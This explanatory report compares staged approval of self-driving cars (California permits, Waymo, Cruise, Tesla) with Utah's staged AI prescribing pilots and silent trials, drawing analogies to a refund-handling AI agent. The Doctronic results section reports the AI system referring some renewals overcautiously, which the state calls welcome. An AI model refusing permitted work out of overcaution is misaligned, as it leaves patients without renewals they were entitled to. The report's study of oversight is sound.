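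Suppose two companies have equally good software that would crash twice in 100,000 miles if nobody intervened. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 40 times over that distance. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over twice. The first company's disengagement rate is 20 times as high, although its cars are no more dangerous and its testing is probably safer.

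Disengagement rates also depend on the route. A car needs less help on an empty suburban road than in a crowded city centre, so a company can halve its rate by changing where it tests. The trend within one company can also mislead, because engineers tend to move to harder routes as the software improves. If companies were publicly ranked by this rate, they would also have an incentive to tell drivers to intervene later.

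To learn more from a disengagement, engineers can simulate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing:

crashes without a driver = disengagements × share that would have ended in a crash + crashes that the driver failed to prevent

If 5% of the first company's 40 disengagements would have ended in a crash, its drivers prevented two crashes in 100,000 miles. But the 5% comes from a simulation, which has the same weaknesses as the simulated customers used to test refund agents.

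California is replacing disengagement reports with measures that depend less on the driver. Companies must report system failures that lead a test driver to take over, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. They must also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A computer can count hard braking without human judgement. But the count misses cars that should have braked and didn't, and it excludes roads with speed limits below 35 miles an hour, including many city streets.

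### RAND's 275 million miles

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 how far cars would have to drive to prove their safety on the road. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the zero-failure bound that the refund shop used for its clean cases. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance needed for 95% confidence is:

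miles = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

The cars must drive all of those miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, and one twice as safe would have about a 22% chance, because it would still cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance. If there are deaths, engineers have to estimate the death rate, and they would need about 8.8 billion miles to get within 20% of the true figure.

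Less severe outcomes are more common, so testing their rates takes far less driving. The table uses the same test and RAND's national rates for human drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

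Good results on minor crashes are only partial evidence about deaths. A car might avoid bumps in slow traffic very well and still respond badly to a stopped lorry on a motorway. Police reports also miss many minor collisions between human drivers, whereas companies with driverless cars may have to report every scrape. Injuries and airbag deployments are a useful compromise, because they are serious enough for somebody to record and happen often enough to compare.

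Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because it would be impossible to drive the necessary miles before selling the cars. Some uncertainty would therefore remain at launch, so a regulator has to decide how much driverless operation to allow while the evidence is incomplete.

### California's three permits

California has allowed self-driving cars in stages. Its rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and those for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The California DMV proposed a major revision in April 2025 and changed the text twice after public comment, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The final rules were approved on 28 April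 2026, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and took effect in parts after that.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 contains the testing rules, and its *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 contains the rules for regular service. The table gives the minimum number of miles a company must drive autonomously on public roads before it can apply for each permission to run without a driver.

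| Permission | Cars | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | A further 50,000 driverless miles | A further 500,000 driverless miles |
| A later change, such as a new city | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Heavy trucks here are goods vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. California did not allow them to operate autonomously until 2026. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each stage can come from other states if the company submits the same reports. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, puts the total required before driverless deployment at 100,000 miles for cars and 1 million for heavy trucks, 200,000 of them in California.

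The mileage requirement for cars provides weak statistical evidence of safety. The 50,000 miles required at each stage are 1/5,500 of RAND's distance, and a car that injured people at ten times the human rate would still have about a 68% chance of driving that far without injuring anyone. The requirement is better seen as a check on coverage, because the company must drive those miles throughout the conditions in which it wants to operate.

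The company must show that its vehicle is safe mainly through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must address hardware and software failures, the limits of the design, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The California DMV reviews the company's argument and can consult outside experts, but its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says the approach preserves self-certification.

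The rules on later changes resemble the separate gates for the refund shop's action classes. A company with a driverless testing permit must apply again if it wants to change any of seven things:

- the level of automation
- the type of road
- the top speed, by more than 15 miles an hour
- the geographic area
- the days or hours of operation
- restrictions on conditions such as weather
- the make or model of vehicle.

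A new version of the driving software is not on the list. An update could change a car's behaviour as much as a new model changes the refund agent's, so a regulator relying on this list alone could be reviewing the record of software no longer in use.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, expanded slowly at first. It opened driverless rides to the public in suburban Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. By the end of 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, and in February 2026 the total passed 200 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

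In a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash record over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers. Their benchmark was the crash rate of human-driven vehicles in the same areas, adjusted for the types of vehicle and road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury.

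The paper also split crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions:

| Outcome at junctions | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Even at the cautious end of these intervals, the human benchmark rate for injury crashes at junctions is more than seven times Waymo's. No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes overall. Waymo's advantage has therefore lasted while its fleet grew and moved into new areas.

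Waymo's employees wrote the comparison, and Waymo supplied the mileage. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because people outside Waymo have a financial reason to file them. A study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent vehicles that have modern safety features, so the age of other people's cars seems to explain little of the gap.

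The 92% reduction in injury claims rests on only two claims, where human drivers would have produced about 26. Allowing for chance in the number of claims, the reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The estimate is therefore imprecise, though even the low end strongly favours Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, so it doesn't rely on Waymo's mileage. This can show, for instance, that junction crashes make up a smaller share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but not that Waymo crashes less often overall.

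This evidence doesn't settle whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would cause about two deaths in 200 million miles. Zero deaths in a driverless fleet over that distance would rule out only a rate above 1.5 per 100 million miles. The count also depends on which crashes are included. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A benchmark that counts every vehicle in a fatal crash would include that Waymo, although it did not cause the crash.

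The journal comparison also covers only 28% of the miles Waymo had driven by February 2026. Later software versions and newer cities account for much of the rest.

### Cruise's crash and suspension

Cars operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had driven more than 5 million miles without a driver by autumn 2023. That August, a second California regulator let the company charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Eight days later, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet.

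On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She suffered severe injuries.

Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a crash, since a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. Here it did further harm because the software had misjudged the crash. A silent system couldn't have revealed the fault, because it would never have had to respond to its own collision. A safety driver would probably have hidden it too, by keeping the car still. Five million miles without such an event would have shown only that it happened less than once in about 1.7 million miles.

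Cruise then lost its permission largely because of what it told regulators. The DMV said that at a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise showed video only up to the first stop and did not disclose the dragging. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm it hired to investigate found that staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection probably interrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

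Cruise's early reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so in staged autonomy terms it was demoted by two stages. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

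### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. That summer it also began carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permit rules apply, with an employee in the driver's seat. In January 2026 it started offering some rides in Austin with no employee in the car, while other cars in the fleet still had one. Texas did not require a state permit like California's when the service opened, so Tesla decided for itself when its evidence was good enough.

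Tesla says on its website that full autonomy depends on reliability far beyond that of human drivers, "as demonstrated by billions of miles of experience". But most of Tesla's experience comes from customers who supervise the car and can take over. Those miles reflect the combined performance of the car and the customer, so they can't count as driverless miles.

By autumn 2026 Tesla had put the Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel, into service in Austin. Cybercabs had eight crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of these happened in driverless service, at about five miles an hour or less. Both crashes with reported injuries happened during faster drives with a test driver on board.

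The test drives were harder, so it would be wrong to conclude that test drivers make the cars more dangerous. Calculating a crash rate from the eight crashes would also require knowing the distance driven in each kind of operation. Even then, a rate based on four crashes would be very uncertain, because a long-run average anywhere from about 1 to 10 could produce four by chance.

Tesla's other robotaxis are Model Ys. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from September 2026 about one that drove over a pothole near roadworks in Dallas at about 29 miles an hour with two riders inside. One rider reported seeking medical care. The service had spread beyond Austin by then, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether the cars are less safe in Dallas.

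Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that crashes have risen faster than miles, both for robotaxis and for Tesla's supervised driving software. The newsletter, a persistent critic of Tesla, reports that crashes with airbag deployments on roads other than highways rose 186% in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports that city driving's share of the software's miles rose from 36% to 42%, so part of the increase may come from harder driving and part from more driving. Tesla says that its supervised software has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. Neither side provides figures like those in Waymo's journal study, which compares driverless crashes with human crashes in the same places.

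### Expansion to new cities

A good driving record in Phoenix is some evidence of how a self-driving car will perform in Austin, but weaker evidence than a good record in Austin. Companies therefore partly start over when they enter a new city. When Waymo planned to enter Tokyo, for example, it first had people drive the cars to collect data, according to a news report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

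Insurers have a standard way to combine old and new evidence, called credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × new rate + (1 − Z) × old rate, where Z = n ÷ (n + k)

- n is the number of miles driven in the new city.
- k is the number of miles at which the new city's record deserves as much weight as the old one. It is smaller when cities differ more from one another.

Suppose a fleet has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles in its old cities and three injury crashes in its first million miles in a new one. If k is 3 million, Z is 25% and the estimate for the new city is 1.35 per million miles. If the cities differ a lot and k is 1 million, Z is 50% and the estimate is 1.9. The refund shop could use the same formula when it extends its agent to a new courier, as long as it has dealt with enough couriers to judge how much they differ.

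California's rule is cruder because it requires the same 25,000 miles whether the new city resembles the old one or has snow, trams and different road markings. Its advantage is that a company must collect new evidence even if it argues that its existing evidence is enough.

### Remote assistance

Driverless cars still rely on people. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the new rules, distinguishes remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a new goal, from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time. A remote assistant is like an employee who answers a question from an AI agent handling refunds. When a remote driver takes control, the software is no longer driving, so a company should report those miles separately.

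Remote control brings its own risks. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a Tesla crash report from 2026 classifies the incident as a collision involving a remote operator. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports and argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's description of the service as highly autonomous. The SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the DMV that it had concerns about the proposed rules on remote driving, and noted that the DMV had described a remote driver as "akin to a test driver". Unlike a person in the car, a remote driver depends on a network connection.

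Staff can also fall behind when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked staff to confirm, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays. A record of driving on ordinary days contains little evidence about how the cars would handle such an outage.

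The refund agent has the same weakness. If it refers 10% of 300 daily requests to staff, they receive 30, but if a courier's system fails and the agent refers 80%, they receive 240. A late refund does much less harm than a car that blocks a fire engine, but tired staff might start approving everything. The shop should therefore test its referral process at the volume it would face on its worst day.

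### Independent data

Outsiders can check a company's safety claims only if they know how many crashes its cars had and how many miles they drove. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but companies can ask the agency to keep parts of the reports confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions limit what the public can learn from federal records. The three crashes involved systems that a human driver is supposed to supervise, so they should be counted separately from robotaxi crashes.

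California's new rules require companies to give the DMV their full federal crash reports and their monthly testing mileage. Cars must also store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies must keep it for three years. That minimum would not have captured the most important part of the Cruise crash, which happened after the first impact. The DMV can ask for more data, but it would first have to know that something was missing.

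Evidence that the company doesn't control is especially valuable. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and the company issued a recall in December. No child was hurt, so a comparison of injury rates would not have revealed the fault.

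The refund shop could likewise give its auditors direct access to payment records and complaints, so that neither the agent's developers nor its manager can choose which cases the auditors see.

### Withdrawing permission

In 2023 the DMV had options between full permission and a ban, since it had already asked Cruise to run fewer cars. The 2026 rules explicitly allow the department to reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or to require a person in the car again. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit, but acts immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

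Local emergency officials have a narrower power to declare an area off limits during an incident. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. This resembles pausing one class of an AI agent's actions, and it lets people with local knowledge act without first proving that the whole fleet is unsafe.

To regain a suspended testing permit, a company must describe how it has dealt with the problem, but it doesn't have to complete a set number of new test miles. This is more lenient than the refund shop's demotion rule, which requires the agent to pass the full gate again. More miles might add little after a crash like Cruise's, because the situation is so rare. A track test with a dummy under the car would check for the fault directly.

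The Cruise case also suggests that operators should treat concealment as a separate reason for demotion. An error reveals a problem with one kind of case, but a misleading report casts doubt on every other result from the same source. If the refund agent's developers hid one wrongly paid claim, the shop would also have to recheck the cases they had reported as correct.

### Where cars differ from software agents

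Miles driven are a natural measure of a car's exposure to risk, and human drivers' crash rates are a well-documented benchmark. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and police and insurers record many of their crashes. An AI agent that pays refunds, edits code and answers customers has no equivalent of a mile, and few companies know how often their own staff make mistakes at the same tasks.

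A car also can't wait for approval, because at 60 miles an hour it travels about 27 metres every second. The refund agent can hold a doubtful payment until the next morning with little harm. Propose-only operation is therefore more practical for many software agents than for cars, and operators can keep it for rare, high-stakes decisions long after routine work is autonomous.

Most software errors do less harm than a serious crash, so operators can accept some and learn from them. A shop that limits its agent's refunds to $50 can observe dozens of mistakes for the price of a minor car repair. Operators don't have this advantage with agents that control medical equipment, industrial machinery or large sums of money.

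Other differences make agents harder to judge. Few road users look for ways to make a car fail, but fraudsters will search for stories that persuade a refund agent. A car company usually controls its own driving software, while a shop may depend on a model that its provider can change or withdraw. A car company also has to build and maintain each additional car, which slows expansion and gives faults time to appear, whereas an operator can raise an agent's limit from 100 cases a day to 10,000 by changing one setting.

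## What do silent trials and staged AI prescribing in medicine show?

In silent trials, some medical AI models that did well in development have failed on new patients. In Utah, which gives some AI systems prescribing authority in stages, physicians have agreed with most of one system's recommendations. This agreement suggests that the system's judgement is close to the physicians', but it doesn't yet show that the system is safe for patients.

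### Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial is the medical version of shadow mode. A model makes predictions about current patients as their records arrive, but the doctors and nurses treating them never see its output. Researchers later compare the predictions with what the doctors found.

Hospitals have an advantage over the refund shop because later tests often show whether a prediction was right. If a model predicts that a baby's kidney is blocked, for example, doctors will usually find out whether it is. The comparison is harder when staff prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and staff give antibiotics in time for their own reasons. A good prediction will then appear in the log as a false alarm.

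*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is what guessing would score. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further groups of silent-trial patients.

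No infant's treatment depended on the faulty predictions. A replay of old cases would probably have missed the format problem, because those images were in the old format. The two further groups also matter, because the researchers had already used the first group to find and fix the faults.

Many silent trials provide less evidence than this one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, found that 75 of 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 met its criteria. Researchers used different names for the method and reported different information. Most studies reported technical scores like the one above, but far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians established on site. The studies also paid less attention to how staff would use the model.

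A model can score well on technical measures and still cause problems in practice. Suppose it catches 90% of patients with a condition and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If ten patients in 1,000 have the condition, the model raises nine correct alarms and 99 false ones. Staff who received those alarms might soon ignore them, but a silent trial can't show whether they would, because staff don't see the alarms.

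### Utah's three agreements

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain rules for a company testing an AI product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept the word "draft" in its title after the parties signed it.

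A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The system either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. It cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician.

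Two later agreements use similar stages. A fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce describes one with Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. The other, with Nolla Health, covers new prescriptions for acne and began in October 2026, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
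|---|---|---|---|
| What the system may do | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | Issue new prescriptions for topical acne treatments |
| Physician reviews every case before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |

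In the first stage, the system only proposes actions. In the second, it can act within set limits and every action is audited. In the third, it has wider authority and only some of its actions are audited. Doctronic's agreement has no silent stage, although the company could have run its system alongside a clinic's ordinary renewals before any patient relied on it. Its proposal instead cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription, which can involve deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

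### Patients or prescriptions

Reports differ on whether Doctronic's first 250 cases are patients or prescriptions in each medication class. The figure is 250 patients in the signed agreement and in the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But a state spokesperson told MedPage Today that physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions in each class, according to a repost by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The law firm Dinsmore also gives 250 renewals per class in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Office can amend the agreement in writing, so the spokesperson may have been describing a later change.

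Counting by class rather than by patient makes a large difference. Doctronic's list has at least nine classes of medicine, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. Counting by patient could leave some medicines almost untested. If 250 patients made one request each, spread evenly over 192 medicines, only about four requests in total would involve the blood-thinning drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. An error with one of these drugs could cause serious bleeding. The refund shop avoids this problem by setting a minimum number of cases for each action class.

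Accounts of the second stage differ too. The agreement requires physicians to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients soon after they are issued. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases at that stage. If that is the current plan, physicians would check renewals for about 100 of those patients instead of all 1,000.

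### Pass marks and what they prove

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure at each stage but sets no thresholds for moving the system forward or back a stage. In the first stage, the measures are the share of requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The second stage adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. The Office can stop the pilot by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason.

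Under Legion's agreement, the system passes the first gate only if physicians agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, and the second only if they agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first gate therefore allows at most four disagreements, or 1.6%. With four disagreements, the 95% upper limit on the long-run disagreement rate is about 3.6%, and even with none it would be 1.2%. A system that physicians disagree with 3% of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing the first gate.

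The second gate allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, which leaves an upper limit of about 1.6% on the true disagreement rate. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% would fail more than half the time. Legion's system has less room for dangerous errors than these limits suggest, because it must refer any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, and it cannot renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

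Nolla's first stage is shorter, although diagnosing a skin condition requires more judgement than renewing a prescription. A hundred cases without an error would put an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, and 500 would lower it to 0.6%. The state has instead limited the possible harm by restricting the system to a short list of creams and similar treatments. The refund shop makes the same trade-off when it lets an agent pay $20 refunds on less evidence than $450 ones.

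### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one physician approved 97% of all recommendations.

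The table shows what these percentages would mean for 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral was overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with the system's decision in 848 of the 1,000 cases (85%). Most disagreements over referrals are harmless in themselves, because a physician handles those patients. The Office wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

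The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because the 655 approved renewals never went to a second physician, so the second review could only raise it. If second physicians had objected to 5% of those renewals, another 33 would have been in doubt. Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small. If it had contained 250 requests, sampling error alone would mean that the long-run agreement rate on renewals could be anywhere from about 86% to 95%.

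Doctronic would have failed Legion's first gate with either figure. But that gate may be unrealistic for Doctronic's broader list of medicines. The State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians each agreed with a system on 98% of requests, they would have to agree with each other on at least 96%. When physicians who decide separately agree less often than that, a system can pass a 98% gate only if they start to follow its recommendations. A very high agreement rate might then indicate automation bias.

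Doctronic also rated how dangerous each disagreement was, using a published scale of medical risk. About three months into the pilot, the company had rated every reported case between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

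These ratings cover only the cases in which a physician objected, so they leave out any bad renewal that both the system and the physician approved. According to Fierce Healthcare, the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the company supplied the AI system, the people who judged it and the analysis of their disagreements. That is a good reason for the independent evaluation that the state has since started, even if the reviewers were not biased.

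The pilot was still in its first stage in August 2026, seven months after it opened. Its original 12-month term began when the agreement was signed in October 2025, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. Under the agreement, the system does not advance to the next stage automatically, and the state says Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety.

### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

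On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. The Board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone must check whether the dose is still right, the medicine still works and side effects have appeared. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

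The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also objected that the Board had not approved its letter in a public meeting, and noted that 11 of its 14 members had signed it. The Board then ratified the letter unanimously at a public meeting on 21 May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

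The state's reply reasonably defends the first stage, as long as the reviewers are vigilant. It is a weaker defence of the later stages, when prescriptions will go out before any physician sees them. The Board's objection applies mainly to those later stages, and the state's answer to it depends on what the first stage can prove.

Some of the physicians' concerns led to changes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list. It also proposed that patients on three blood-thinning drugs answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The original agreement did not set different requirements for different kinds of renewal. The state later reported that it had removed one drug and clarified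 the process for others.

The Office also dealt with liability, since a company that must pay for its system's errors has more reason to look for them. Doctronic's public terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state had never waived patients' right to sue, and it proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start.

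By August the Office and the Board had formed a joint working group. The state is also considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation from November that defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A physician who audits a sample of renewals a month later would not meet that definition.

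### Agreement and patient safety

Agreement with a physician is a useful first check, because a system whose decisions physicians often reject is unlikely to be safe. But the American College of Physicians (2026) warned the Board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and several reasons support this warning.

The most important problem is that the reviewer may miss the same facts as the system, because physicians judged each renewal from the information that the AI system had gathered. Suppose a hospital told a patient last month to stop taking a medicine because of kidney damage. The pharmacy record still lists the prescription, and the patient forgets to mention the hospital visit. The system recommends renewal, the physician agrees, and the log records a success. At the May meeting, the Board's chair, Alan Smith, made a similar point about patients who leave out part of their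 medical history.

The Office acknowledged this problem in its memo. It called pharmacy data a "fill record" and a full health record a "clinical narrative", and said that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's system handles. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment. It reasoned that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record, and that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate.

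That argument has some force, since the fair comparison is with the care patients would otherwise get. The memo also argues, less convincingly, that a full record would add little because the list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo itself proposes laboratory tests for blood thinners and a diuretic on the list.

An agreement rate, like average accuracy, also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. A wrong renewal could cause a haemorrhage, but a refusal can also do serious harm if the patient runs out of medicine. The memo cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so a system that refused every doubtful case would not necessarily be the safest.

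Finally, the system may change after physicians have judged it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The agreement provides for continuous improvement but doesn't restart the count of reviewed patients after an update. Physicians considered 69% of the system's referrals appropriate, so if a looser version approved 100 of the requests now referred, chosen at random, about 69 would be requests that physicians would have wanted to see.

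The state could learn more by having independent physicians decide a random sample of the same renewals, with each patient's full health record and without seeing the system's recommendation. This would reveal some errors that Doctronic's reviewers could not have noticed, but it would still measure physicians' opinions rather than what happened to patients.

Measuring safety directly requires comparing outcomes, such as hospital visits for bleeding or uncontrolled blood pressure, between patients who use the system and similar patients who renew in the ordinary way. Random assignment would make the comparison fair, since people who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier than those who don't. The comparison would also include the harm the system prevents by helping people stay on their medicine.

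Such a trial would have to be larger than the first two stages of Doctronic's pilot, which cover 1,250 patients in total. Suppose 0.5% of patients have a serious problem with their medicine within three months of an ordinary renewal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group. The agreement also only requires the company to report the harms it becomes aware of.
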